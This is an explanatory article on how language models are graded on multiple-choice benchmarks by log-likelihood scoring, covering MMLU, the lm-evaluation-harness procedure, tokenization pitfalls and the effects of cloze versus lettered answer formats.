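# Log-likelihood scoring of multiple-choice answers in language model evaluation

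## What does it mean to score a multiple-choice answer by its probability?

Log-likelihood scoring is a method of grading language models on multiple-choice tests. Evaluation software gives the model a question, reads the probability the model assigns to each answer option, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. The model generates no text, so it cannot explain its choice or decline to answer.

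A language model already produces the probabilities that this scoring method uses. The model takes in a text, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It then gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on simulating survey respondents with OpenAI's model GPT-3, writes the probability of token n given all the tokens before it as p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

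Evaluators usually work with the logarithm of a probability. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of zero, and less probable tokens have more negative log-probabilities. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately. Adding the log-probabilities instead avoids this problem. The sum, called the string's log-likelihood, ranks strings in the same order as their probabilities.

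GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model continues a document, and a question in the prompt is the start of that document. Chatbots run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, as GPT-3 with additional training on requests to follow instructions, and as better than the original on a variety of tasks. Log-likelihood scoring works on both kinds of model, but it became common when the models being tested were base models.

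### One question, two ways to get an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, on which researchers compare models. One of the best-known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues compiled 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a statistical audit, counts 14,042 questions in the test portion. The audit disputes the widespread practice of treating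 a model's single accuracy figure as a measure of general capability.

Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* uses an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell to explain how this scoring works. The options are (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through hexokinase, and (D) through a different family of transporters. The correct answer is A.

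In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Up to five solved questions follow, then the new question with its lettered options, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". A prompt with solved examples is called few-shot, or 5-shot if it has five, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, stresses that the examples don't change the model's parameters. They are only part of the text the model continues, where they show what kind of continuation fits. On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with them.

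Suppose that a model reads the glucose prompt and produces the distribution below. The figures are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| A | 0.22 | −1.51 |
| B | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| C | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| D | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| All other tokens together | 0.18 | |

Log-likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model earns the point, even though "The" is more probable than any letter.

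The other way to get an answer is generative scoring, in which the model writes a response and the evaluator extracts an answer from it. If the program always picks the most probable token, this model's response begins with "The", and the answer, which comes later in the sentence, need not be A. In a more extreme example from Hugging Face, also made up, the most probable next token is "Zygote". An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of the four letters can still mark that model correct, but one who reads the generated text has to mark it wrong.

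The first published MMLU results mixed the two approaches. For GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four letters. For UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had trained on question-answering data, they generated an answer and chose the option that shared the most tokens with it. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Both scores appear in one table, but GPT-3's is the share of questions on which the correct letter was the most probable of the four, while UnifiedQA's is the share on which the generated answer overlapped most with the correct option.

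An accuracy score also discards most of the information in the probabilities. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.22 and the next most likely letter 0.19 gets the same point as a model that gives the correct letter 0.99. A high probability doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy in that subject by as much as 24 percentage points.

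### Why evaluators compare fixed options

Grading what a model writes, which seems the more natural test, is difficult because one answer can take many forms. A model might answer the glucose question with "GLUT4", with "a transporter protein in the membrane carries it in", or with a paragraph on facilitated diffusion that names the protein halfway through. A teacher would accept all of these, but a program that looks for an exact match would reject most of them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They argue that it is hard to escape because the best available tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

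Free-form answers are hard to grade, and evaluators have tried several methods. Expert human graders are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in unexpected words can score poorly. Evaluators can also have one language model grade another, but the grader's errors then affect the scores. Some fields avoid most of these problems because a program can check the result directly, for example by running code against tests. No such check exists for general knowledge, so the most common solution is to restrict the possible answers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU a multiple-choice test because generated language is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

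A model can write anything in reply to a multiple-choice question, and base models are especially unpredictable. Brown and colleagues ran into this problem on LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence, so a base model also assigns probability to other reasonable continuations. Solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy to 86.4%, from 76.2% with no examples. But examples only make other continuations less likely, whereas comparing a fixed list of options excludes them from the scoring.

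Restricting the model to the listed answers also helps it. As Hugging Face points out, this gives the model information about what the answer looks like, and weaker models may benefit too much from that. A model that would never have produced the term "GLUT4" on its own can still rank it first among four choices.

Log-likelihood scoring is also attractive because it takes less computation than generating a written answer. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), a study of substitutes for generative tests that need less computation, counts one forward step, or run of the model, for each option, against one for each token of a written answer. Four options therefore take at most four runs, while an explanation of 200 tokens takes 200, which must run one after another. If the options are single letters, one run is enough, because all four probabilities appear in the same distribution. The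 method saves computation by leaving out written reasoning, which can lower scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found worse results with log-likelihood scoring than with generated answers on every multiple-choice benchmark it covered.

The results are also easy to repeat, which is partly why *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a set of higher-level mathematics questions, uses the method. Generated answers can vary with the rule for picking tokens, and an extraction program can miss a correct choice inside a conversational sentence. Log-likelihood scoring involves no random draw and no text to parse. In practice, repeated runs agree closely, though not always perfectly. When *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation on two benchmarks, at least 99.5% of each model's choices were the same.

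The CompMath paper also claims that the method reduces the influence of the order of the options. That is certainly true when the prompt contains only the question and the software scores each answer's text separately, because the options never appear together. When the prompt lists the options beside their letters, as MMLU's does, their order can still affect the probabilities.

### From GPT-3's evaluation to a shared tool

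Most evaluators follow a procedure that goes back to the GPT-3 paper. For multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, added the new question, and compared the likelihood GPT-3 assigned to each possible completion. They had the model write its own answer only when a task offered no options.

Some of the benchmarks Brown and colleagues used already suited a text predictor, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions. GPT-3 reached 79.3% on it with examples in the prompt. Other benchmarks needed adapting, such as ARC, a collection of school science questions that dates from 2018, before anyone tested models with few-shot prompts. Brown and colleagues turned it into a completion task by showing the question alone and scoring the text of each answer as a possible continuation. In tasks with two possible labels, they used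 meaningful words, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, so that the options were plausible text.

OpenAI did not release the code behind these evaluations, so anyone who wanted to compare a new model with GPT-3 had to rebuild the tests from a short description that left many details unspecified. Biderman and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to recover every detail that affects a score without the original code. They consider even the prompts printed in a paper a poor substitute, because authors often tidy them up for human readers.

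The method spread anyway. MMLU, which appeared four months after the GPT-3 paper, compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) presents a family of base models and cites the GPT-3 paper for its test conditions. On multiple-choice tasks, it selects the completion with the highest likelihood. Work on base models still uses this approach. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of how to choose reliable test set-ups for these models, defines a multiple-choice score by the log-likelihood of each answer given the question.

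Much of this testing uses the lm-evaluation-harness, software that runs many benchmarks on many models in a uniform way. EleutherAI, now a non-profit research lab, built it in 2021. The lab began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3 (EleutherAI, 2021). According to the documentation of EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the harness was originally meant to compare their models' results with those in the GPT-3 paper. It now covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, and hundreds of papers have used it. It also powered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose MMLU scores were disputed in 2023.

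In the harness, a benchmark's configuration file sets the questions, the wording of the prompt and the rule for computing the final score, while a separate component communicates with the model. The harness can request generated text, a measure of how well the model predicts whole documents, or the log-likelihood of a given string after a given prompt. Multiple-choice scoring uses the log-likelihood request, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Developers who publish a model's weights automatically provide that access, but many companies that offer a model only as an online service do not. EleutherAI lists generated text as the only kind of request the harness can make to OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat services.

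## How does an evaluation harness compute the score?

Published descriptions of log-likelihood scoring are often incomplete, so Biderman and colleagues described the harness's full procedure in enough detail for a reader to reimplement it.

### From two strings to one number

The procedure starts with two strings, the prompt x and one option y. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns the prompt into n tokens and the option into m tokens. The harness then takes five steps:

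1. It joins the two token sequences, prompt first, and drops the option's last token.
2. It runs the model once on the remaining n + m − 1 tokens. At every position, the model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.
3. It keeps the logits at the last m positions, which predict the option's tokens, and discards the earlier ones, which predict the prompt's own tokens.
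4. It applies a function called log-softmax, which turns the logits into log-probabilities.
5. At each of the m positions, it looks up the log-probability of the token that the option has there, and it adds up these values.

As a formula, with yᵢ for the option's i-th token and i running from 1 to m:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term depends on the prompt and the option's earlier tokens, even where the model would have picked different tokens. The harness repeats the five steps for every option and chooses the option with the largest sum.

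Log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit at a position so that the resulting probabilities add up to one over the whole vocabulary, not just the options. An option's log-likelihood therefore falls when the model gives more probability to words that aren't among the options.

The harness drops the last token from the model's input because nothing after it needs predicting. A diagram in *Custom Model Backend*, a page of the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, shows a prompt of four tokens and a continuation of six. The model receives the first nine tokens and returns nine predictions. The harness discards the first three, which are for the prompt's second, third and fourth tokens, and keeps the six for the continuation.

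One run is enough because the whole option is known in advance, unlike a reply that the model has yet to write. Causal masking restricts each position to the tokens up to that point, so the prediction after the fifth token is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another hundred tokens. A single run on the full text therefore produces the same predictions as a separate run for each position. Training relies on the same property, which lets a model learn from every position of a document at once.

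### Two worked examples

Suppose a prompt lists four lettered options and the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.05 to C and 0.02 to D. The remaining 0.63 goes to other words. The log-likelihoods are −1.61, −2.30, −3.00 and −3.91, so the harness chooses A.

The four letters together have a probability of 0.37, and A has 54% of that. Accuracy doesn't depend on this share, because dividing all four probabilities by 0.37 leaves their order unchanged. Some other measures do, such as the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. If A is correct, the Brier score here is about 0.31, where 0 would be perfect. A model that put all its probability on the four letters in the same proportions would get the same Brier score. Yet the model in this example gave A a probability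 of only 0.2, and a reply sampled from its probabilities would probably have begun with something other than one of the four letters.

Suppose an option has two tokens, with log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.3. Their sum is −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22. Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities, 0.30 and 0.74, gives the same result. Each further token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative, so long options tend to score lower than short ones, and many evaluators correct for length.

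The 0.22 is the probability that the model's text would begin with these two tokens. The harness does not check whether the model would stop after them.

### The cost of each option

Single-token options don't require an extra run of the model, even when other options are longer. For example, suppose a question has the options "yes", "no" and "it depends", and "yes" and "no" are single tokens. To score "it depends", the harness has to run the model on the prompt and the start of that option. The output includes the model's prediction for the position right after the prompt, which covers every token in the vocabulary, including "yes" and "no". One run therefore supplies all three scores, just as it does for four single-letter options.

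When options are several tokens long, each one needs its own run, and a simple program processes the whole prompt again every time. With a prompt of 800 tokens and four options of ten tokens each, the model processes 3,236 tokens, of which 2,400 are repeats. Many systems avoid this by storing the intermediate results for a text and reusing them when another request begins the same way. *SwiftCache* (2026), a paper on running chatbots efficiently, calls this prefix caching and gives conversations as a typical use, since every new message follows the same earlier ones. It suits multiple-choice questions just as well, since every option follows the same prompt. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026), which studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times, uses an evaluation that processes the question once, copies the stored results to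 every candidate answer and scores each answer from there. In the example above, this would reduce the total to 836 tokens.

Some scoring rules need additional runs. PMI normalization compares each option's log-likelihood with and without the question, so the harness must also score every option after an empty prompt.

Scoring one question takes little compute, but the total grows quickly over many runs. The evaluations for *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* took roughly 11,000 GPU hours for models with two billion parameters and another 7,000 for three larger models. Both figures include tests with generated text, so log-likelihood scoring alone took less. Most of the 11,000 hours went to a Norwegian benchmark, which the researchers ran on many checkpoints from each model's training, with many prompts, formats and ways of generating answers.

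### Requests and task files

To connect a new kind of model to the harness, a programmer writes three functions, one for each type of request:

| Request | What the harness sends | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| `loglikelihood` | A prompt and a continuation | The continuation's log-likelihood, and whether the model's most probable tokens would spell it out |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | One text | The log-likelihood of the whole text |
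| `generate_until` | A prompt and settings for generation | The text that the model writes before a stopping point |

Requests are written in plain text, which each model's own tokenizer converts into tokens, so the same test works for models that split text differently. Biderman and colleagues therefore treat a model and its tokenizer as a single system.

According to *Concepts & Architecture* in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, a multiple-choice task needs one log-probability for each option. MMLU's 14,042 test questions, with four options each, therefore become 56,168 pairs of prompt and option.

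An online service can handle a `loglikelihood` request only if it returns log-probabilities for its input text, according to the documentation of EleutherAI's harness, *lm-eval 0.4.12* (May 2026). Log-probabilities for the text the model generates are not enough, because the evaluator supplies the answer option as part of the input.

A task is usually a short text file in a format called YAML, in which each line gives a field's name and its value. These are the main fields for one subject of MMLU:

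| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_path` | `cais/mmlu` | Says where to find the questions |
| `fewshot_split` | `dev` | Names the part of the dataset that supplies the solved examples |
| `output_type` | `multiple_choice` | Makes the harness score every option |
| `doc_to_text` | A template with the question, the four lettered options and "Answer:" | Builds the prompt |
| `doc_to_choice` | `["A", "B", "C", "D"]` | Lists the strings to score |
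| `doc_to_target` | `answer` | Names the dataset column that identifies the correct option |
| `metric_list` | `acc`, with `mean` | Counts correct choices and averages them |

In the template, double braces mark where the harness inserts text from the dataset. For the glucose question, `{{choices[0]}}` becomes the text of the first option, because the numbering starts at zero.

Small edits to this file produce a different test. If `doc_to_choice` names the column with the options' texts, the harness scores those texts instead of the letters. A file can also reuse the settings in another file. ARC has an easy and a challenging part, and the file for the challenging part needs only three lines, which include the file for the easy part, name the new task and select the challenging questions.

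The current documentation also describes a shorter way to define a task. The programmer names the dataset columns for the question, the options and the answer, then adds the line `formats: mcqa`. The harness then builds the lettered prompt, which avoids mistakes in handwritten templates. Adding `@generate` to the task's name on the command line switches the same questions to generative scoring, which makes the two methods easier to compare.

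### From log-likelihoods to a reported score

The measure `acc` is ordinary accuracy. The harness scores each question 1 or 0 and reports the average. According to *Scoring & Metrics* in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, if a multiple-choice task doesn't specify any measures, the harness reports `acc` and `acc_norm`, which adjusts for the options' length.

The harness also records whether the model would have produced an option exactly if it had always picked the most probable token. This greedy-match check tests whether each of the option's tokens was the most probable in the entire vocabulary at its position. It needs no additional run of the model, because step 2 has already produced all the logits.

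An option can win the comparison and still fail the check, as A did in the earlier glucose example. A was the most probable of the four letters, so the model gets the point, but "The" was more probable than A, so the model would not have begun its reply with A. In the example with 0.20 for A, the result depends on how the other 0.63 is distributed, and A passes if no other token has more than 0.20. The model could then pass the check even though most of its randomly drawn replies would begin with something else.

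Tasks with a single continuation have no options to compare, so the harness measures accuracy with the greedy-match check. It also offers a stricter measure for multiple-choice tasks, `exact_match_mc`, which gives a point only if the correct option passes the check.

The harness reports a standard error with each score by default. For an average such as accuracy, this is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, divided by the square root of the number of questions. A model that gets 60% of MMLU right has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The challenging part of ARC has only 1,172 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Biderman and colleagues describe the default as a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing questions and measures how much the score varies. The code in *Metrics*, part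 of the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, now uses the simple formula for averages and keeps the bootstrap for measures without one.

The standard error estimates how much the score would change with a new set of questions from the same source. It doesn't include the effect of changing how the evaluator asks the questions, which is sometimes larger.

### Where the prompt ends and the option begins

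Step 1 joins two lists of tokens, and the result can differ from the tokens of the joined text. *SuperBPE* (2025), which introduces a new kind of tokenizer, illustrates the problem with a vocabulary of three tokens: A, B and AB. The tokenizer always turns the text "AB" into the token AB, so the token A is never followed by the token B in the training data. If an evaluator gives the model the prompt "A" and scores the continuation "B", the model will assign B a probability close to zero, however common the text "AB" is.

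The effect can be very large in a real model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama model the prompt "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of 0.002, although hardly any other letter makes sense. It had learned that "processing" is a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" were evidence that the word was not "processing". The model gave the whole phrase a probability about 30 million times lower when "processing" was split this way than in the usual tokenization.

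Evaluation prompts can easily end with a space. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the last token in "Answer: A" is normally the space and the letter A together. A prompt that ends with "Answer:" and a space splits this token. The harness avoids the problem by moving any spaces at the end of the prompt to the start of the option. The same rule appears in *LM Base Class*, the lm-evaluation-harness documentation for programmers who connect new models: if the prompt is "hello", the continuation should be " world", with the space in front.

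Not everyone follows this rule. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of this space, found both conventions in published research and inconsistent practice even within Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation software. Leaving the space in the prompt might help the model connect its answer to the list of options, because the scored token would then be the same as the one in the list, where each letter starts a line and its token has no space.

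The study tested both conventions on 15 models, and the results favour the harness's rule. On MMLU without solved examples, every model scored higher when the space belonged to the letter's token, and for 13 of them the difference was statistically significant. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% |
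| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |

Most of the differences are small, but they can change a ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first when the space was in the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B came first when it was in the letter's token. Llama 3.1 8B's gain of 2.46 points is about six times the standard error that the harness would report for its score. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on one of the study's five other benchmarks.

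Further tests with Llama 3.1 8B help to explain the gap. When the researchers labelled the options with numbers, accuracy was 62.21% under both conventions. This model's tokenizer never merges a space with a digit, so both conventions produce the same final token. The gap did not widen when the researchers put a space before each letter in the list to match the token with the space. Matching the list therefore seems to matter less than using the tokenization that the model saw in training. With five solved examples in the prompt, a gap of 1.88 points remained, even though the examples used the same convention as the question. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the gap shrank to 0.47 points and was no longer statistically significant.

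Moving spaces doesn't help in languages written without spaces between words. Xu and colleagues compared seven tokenizers on Chinese text and found that between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. They then gave models the trivial task of repeating a sentence, and supplied its beginning, cut off at one of these boundaries. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the prompt ended at a token boundary, and larger models did no better. German compound words and computer code caused similar failures.

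Cutting the text between the prompt and the option is riskiest when the options complete an unfinished sentence. The cut can change the ranking because it may lower some options' log-likelihoods more than others. If one option begins with a character that normally merges with the end of the prompt into a single token, and another does not, the first option loses probability for a reason unrelated to its meaning.

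Token healing, one of several remedies developed for text generation, removes the last token or tokens of the prompt and has the model generate that part again, requiring the output to match the removed text. Xu and colleagues got mixed results with it. The method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) accounts for all the token sequences that could cover the prompt, and restored accuracy on the repetition task to 100%. Biderman and colleagues leave open how best to handle the remaining cases in evaluation.

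## Is the model scored on the answer's letter or on its text?

The evaluator has to choose which string the harness scores for each option. Suppose the question is "What is the Earth's core mostly made of?" and option B is "iron". The evaluator can score the letter "B" or the word "iron", and can list the options in the prompt or leave them out. These choices lead to three common formats.

In the cloze format, the prompt holds only the question:

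```
Question: What does the Earth's core mostly consist of?
Answer:
```

The lettered and hybrid formats share a longer prompt:

```
Question: What does the Earth's core mostly consist of?
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

They differ in the strings that the harness scores after "Answer:".

| Format | Options in the prompt? | Strings scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | No | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |
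| Lettered | Yes | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Hybrid | Yes | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |

The question is shortened from one in ARC that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) use as an example in *OLMES*, a proposed evaluation standard. The original asks "which of the following materials" makes up the core, and the cloze version keeps these words even though no list follows.

The GPT-3 paper introduced the cloze format for ARC, while MMLU has used letters from the start. The hybrid format is less common. According to Biderman and colleagues, the developers of GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon used it when they released those models, and the harness used it for MMLU before version 0.4.0.

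### What a model needs for each format

In the cloze format, the model can't compare the options or rule any out, because it never sees them together. This matters most when the right answer depends on the alternatives. For example, if a question asks which of these animals is the heaviest, and the options are a cat, a goat, a dog and a horse, a model that sees only the question has no reason to expect a horse. Gu and colleagues point out that the format also can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

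An option's wording affects its cloze score too. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue that the cloze score mixes how likely an option is to be the answer with how likely its wording is in general. If a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, the correct one may score lower than a wrong one because Shakespeare's phrasing is unusual. To measure the effect, they randomly changed the capitalization of the options in three benchmarks and tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. Its accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points in the cloze format and 1.3 points in the lettered format. Stray spaces in the options lowered accuracy by 10.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

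The lettered format is less sensitive to wording because the harness scores only the letters. But it adds a step, because the model has to identify iron as the answer and then give the letter beside it. Robinson and colleagues use the term "symbol binding" for the ability to connect an option with its letter. A model with this ability should choose the same option regardless of the order. GPT-3 failed to do this on a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. It chose A both when A was pizza and when the researchers reversed the list so that A was French beans.

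One study compared models by presenting each question with its options in every possible order and measuring how often a model chose its own most frequent answer. Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that always answers A chooses each option in six of them and scores 25%, while a model that always chooses the same answer text scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. On 100 questions from the science benchmark OpenBookQA, Codex and the largest version of InstructGPT (an early instruction-tuned model) were about twice as consistent as GPT-3. The older and smaller GPT-2 scored close to 25%.

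Accuracy on all 500 OpenBookQA questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, followed the same pattern:

| Model | Cloze, best of three scoring rules | Lettered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

InstructGPT and Codex both started from GPT-3's weights. Further training raised their lettered scores by 36 and 42 points, but their cloze scores by only 1 and 8. Most of the gain in lettered scores therefore probably came from handling the format better rather than from new knowledge of science.

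Robinson and colleagues then tested Codex on 20 benchmarks. With solved examples, the lettered format gave higher scores than the cloze format on all but four, and the average gain was 9.7 points. The comparison favored the cloze format, because for each benchmark they used whichever cloze scoring rule had worked best on the test questions. Three of the four exceptions have short options, often a single word, so wording can distort their cloze scores less.

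The hybrid format lets the model compare the options without producing a letter. However, a lettered list makes a letter the natural continuation after "Answer:", so the options' texts may all receive little probability. The wording and length of those texts still affect the result.

### How far the format can change a score

Biderman and colleagues measured the effect on five base models from 2022 and 2023, with no solved examples in the prompt. The figures below are percentages with 95% confidence intervals.

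| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.8 | 26.6 ± 2.5 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.8 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 29.1 ± 0.8 | 25.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 ± 2.8 | 42.8 ± 2.8 | 39.8 ± 0.8 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.9 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 58.6 ± 0.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 2.2 | 59.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 0.7 |

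Switching ARC-Challenge from scoring the answer's text (cloze) to scoring its letter raised Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14, to about chance level. Llama-2-7B scored about the same in both formats, so Mistral-7B's lead over it grew from about 7 points to about 30.

The largest gap was on the easier part of ARC, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% ± 1.8 in the cloze format and 26.5% ± 1.8 in the lettered one. The researchers looked at the model's generated text and found that the model failed to follow the lettered format.

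EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on its own dataset, the Pile. Biderman and colleagues imagine that the GPT-3 paper had made scoring on letters the standard. Models trained on the Pile would then have looked extremely weak, and the developers could have concluded that their dataset was "garbage". They might have spent months of work and computing time on the wrong problem. This hypothetical is plausible because the developers could not have told from a score of 26.5% that the same model can reach 72.4%.

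The hybrid format barely helped the weaker models, which suggests that letters were not their only difficulty. Falcon-7B scored 29.1% on MMLU in this test, while Gu and colleagues measured 42.1% in the cloze format with five solved examples in the prompt. The examples may explain part of the gap, but the list of options may also have hindered the model.

The cloze format understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93.7% with letters, so its error rate was almost five times as high when the prompt didn't list the options. Scores are sometimes published without naming the format. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", while Hugging Face's leaderboard showed 60.2% under the same description. Gu and colleagues explain that Meta used letters and Hugging Face used the cloze format.

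### How models learn to answer with letters

A chance-level score in the lettered format doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, and the weakest 8 scored near chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. This affects how to interpret early MMLU results, which made success look like an ability that only large models have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported that the 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 25%, the level of guessing, while the largest versions did much better.

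Training data can give a model practice with the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, study what happens when developers use their knowledge of evaluation tasks during training. For example, a developer might add exam questions with lettered options to the training data. This distorts comparisons with models that had no such practice, though it isn't cheating in the way that training on the test's own questions would be.

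Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for it by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing. Without this correction, newer models seemed to make better use of their training compute than older ones. With it, both groups followed the same relationship between compute and MMLU accuracy, and accuracy began to rise in much smaller models. The models may also have learned some of the subject matter from the additional data, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

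In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the lettered format with a task that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested could name the colour without the letters, so an error in the lettered version had to come from the format. They then ran the task on successive checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, even though some of these checkpoints still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

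Two other studies found that models learn to answer by letter relatively late in training. Gu and colleagues tracked a slightly earlier version of OLMo 7B on MMLU. Its lettered score stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens of training, while its cloze score was already informative. The lettered score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's training. The model took 70,000 steps to become competent at completing statements of facts, 85,000 at answering open questions and 99,000 at answering multiple-choice questions.

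Larger models seem to need less training to learn the multiple-choice format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reinitialized Qwen2.5 models with 80 random seeds and continued their training on data that included 10% MMLU material. The smaller models split into those that learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and those that scored near 0%, far below chance, because they could not handle the format. Larger models learned the format reliably from the same data.

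Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps because programs constantly refer to values by name or by position in a list. But code alone was not enough, since CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, was hardly more consistent than GPT-2.

Format doesn't explain every late jump in accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared MMLU with RACE, a set of English reading exams that uses a similar prompt. MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until the models' prediction error on training text fell below a threshold, but RACE accuracy followed a quite different curve. The researchers suspect that MMLU's questions are harder. So a model may need symbol binding to score well when answers are lettered, but it also needs to know the answers.

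### From the chosen option to its letter

Studies of models' internal states indicate that choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 ARC-Easy questions using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal values. Right after the last option, a probe could already identify the model's choice. Near the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, a probe could identify the choice only in the later layers.

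Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the options' texts in place to test whether the early signal represented an option or a letter. The early signal still identified the position of the chosen text but no longer predicted its letter. The signal near the end of the prompt predicted the new letter. These results are consistent with the model first selecting "iron" and later its letter.

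To find where a model selects the answer's letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question twice with the options in different positions, so that the answer was A in one run and B in the other. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B, copying the values after layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the answer. They traced this effect to a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. When they replaced the usual letters with Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers still favoured A, B, C and D, which did not appear in the prompt. The model switched to the correct symbols only at layer 29.

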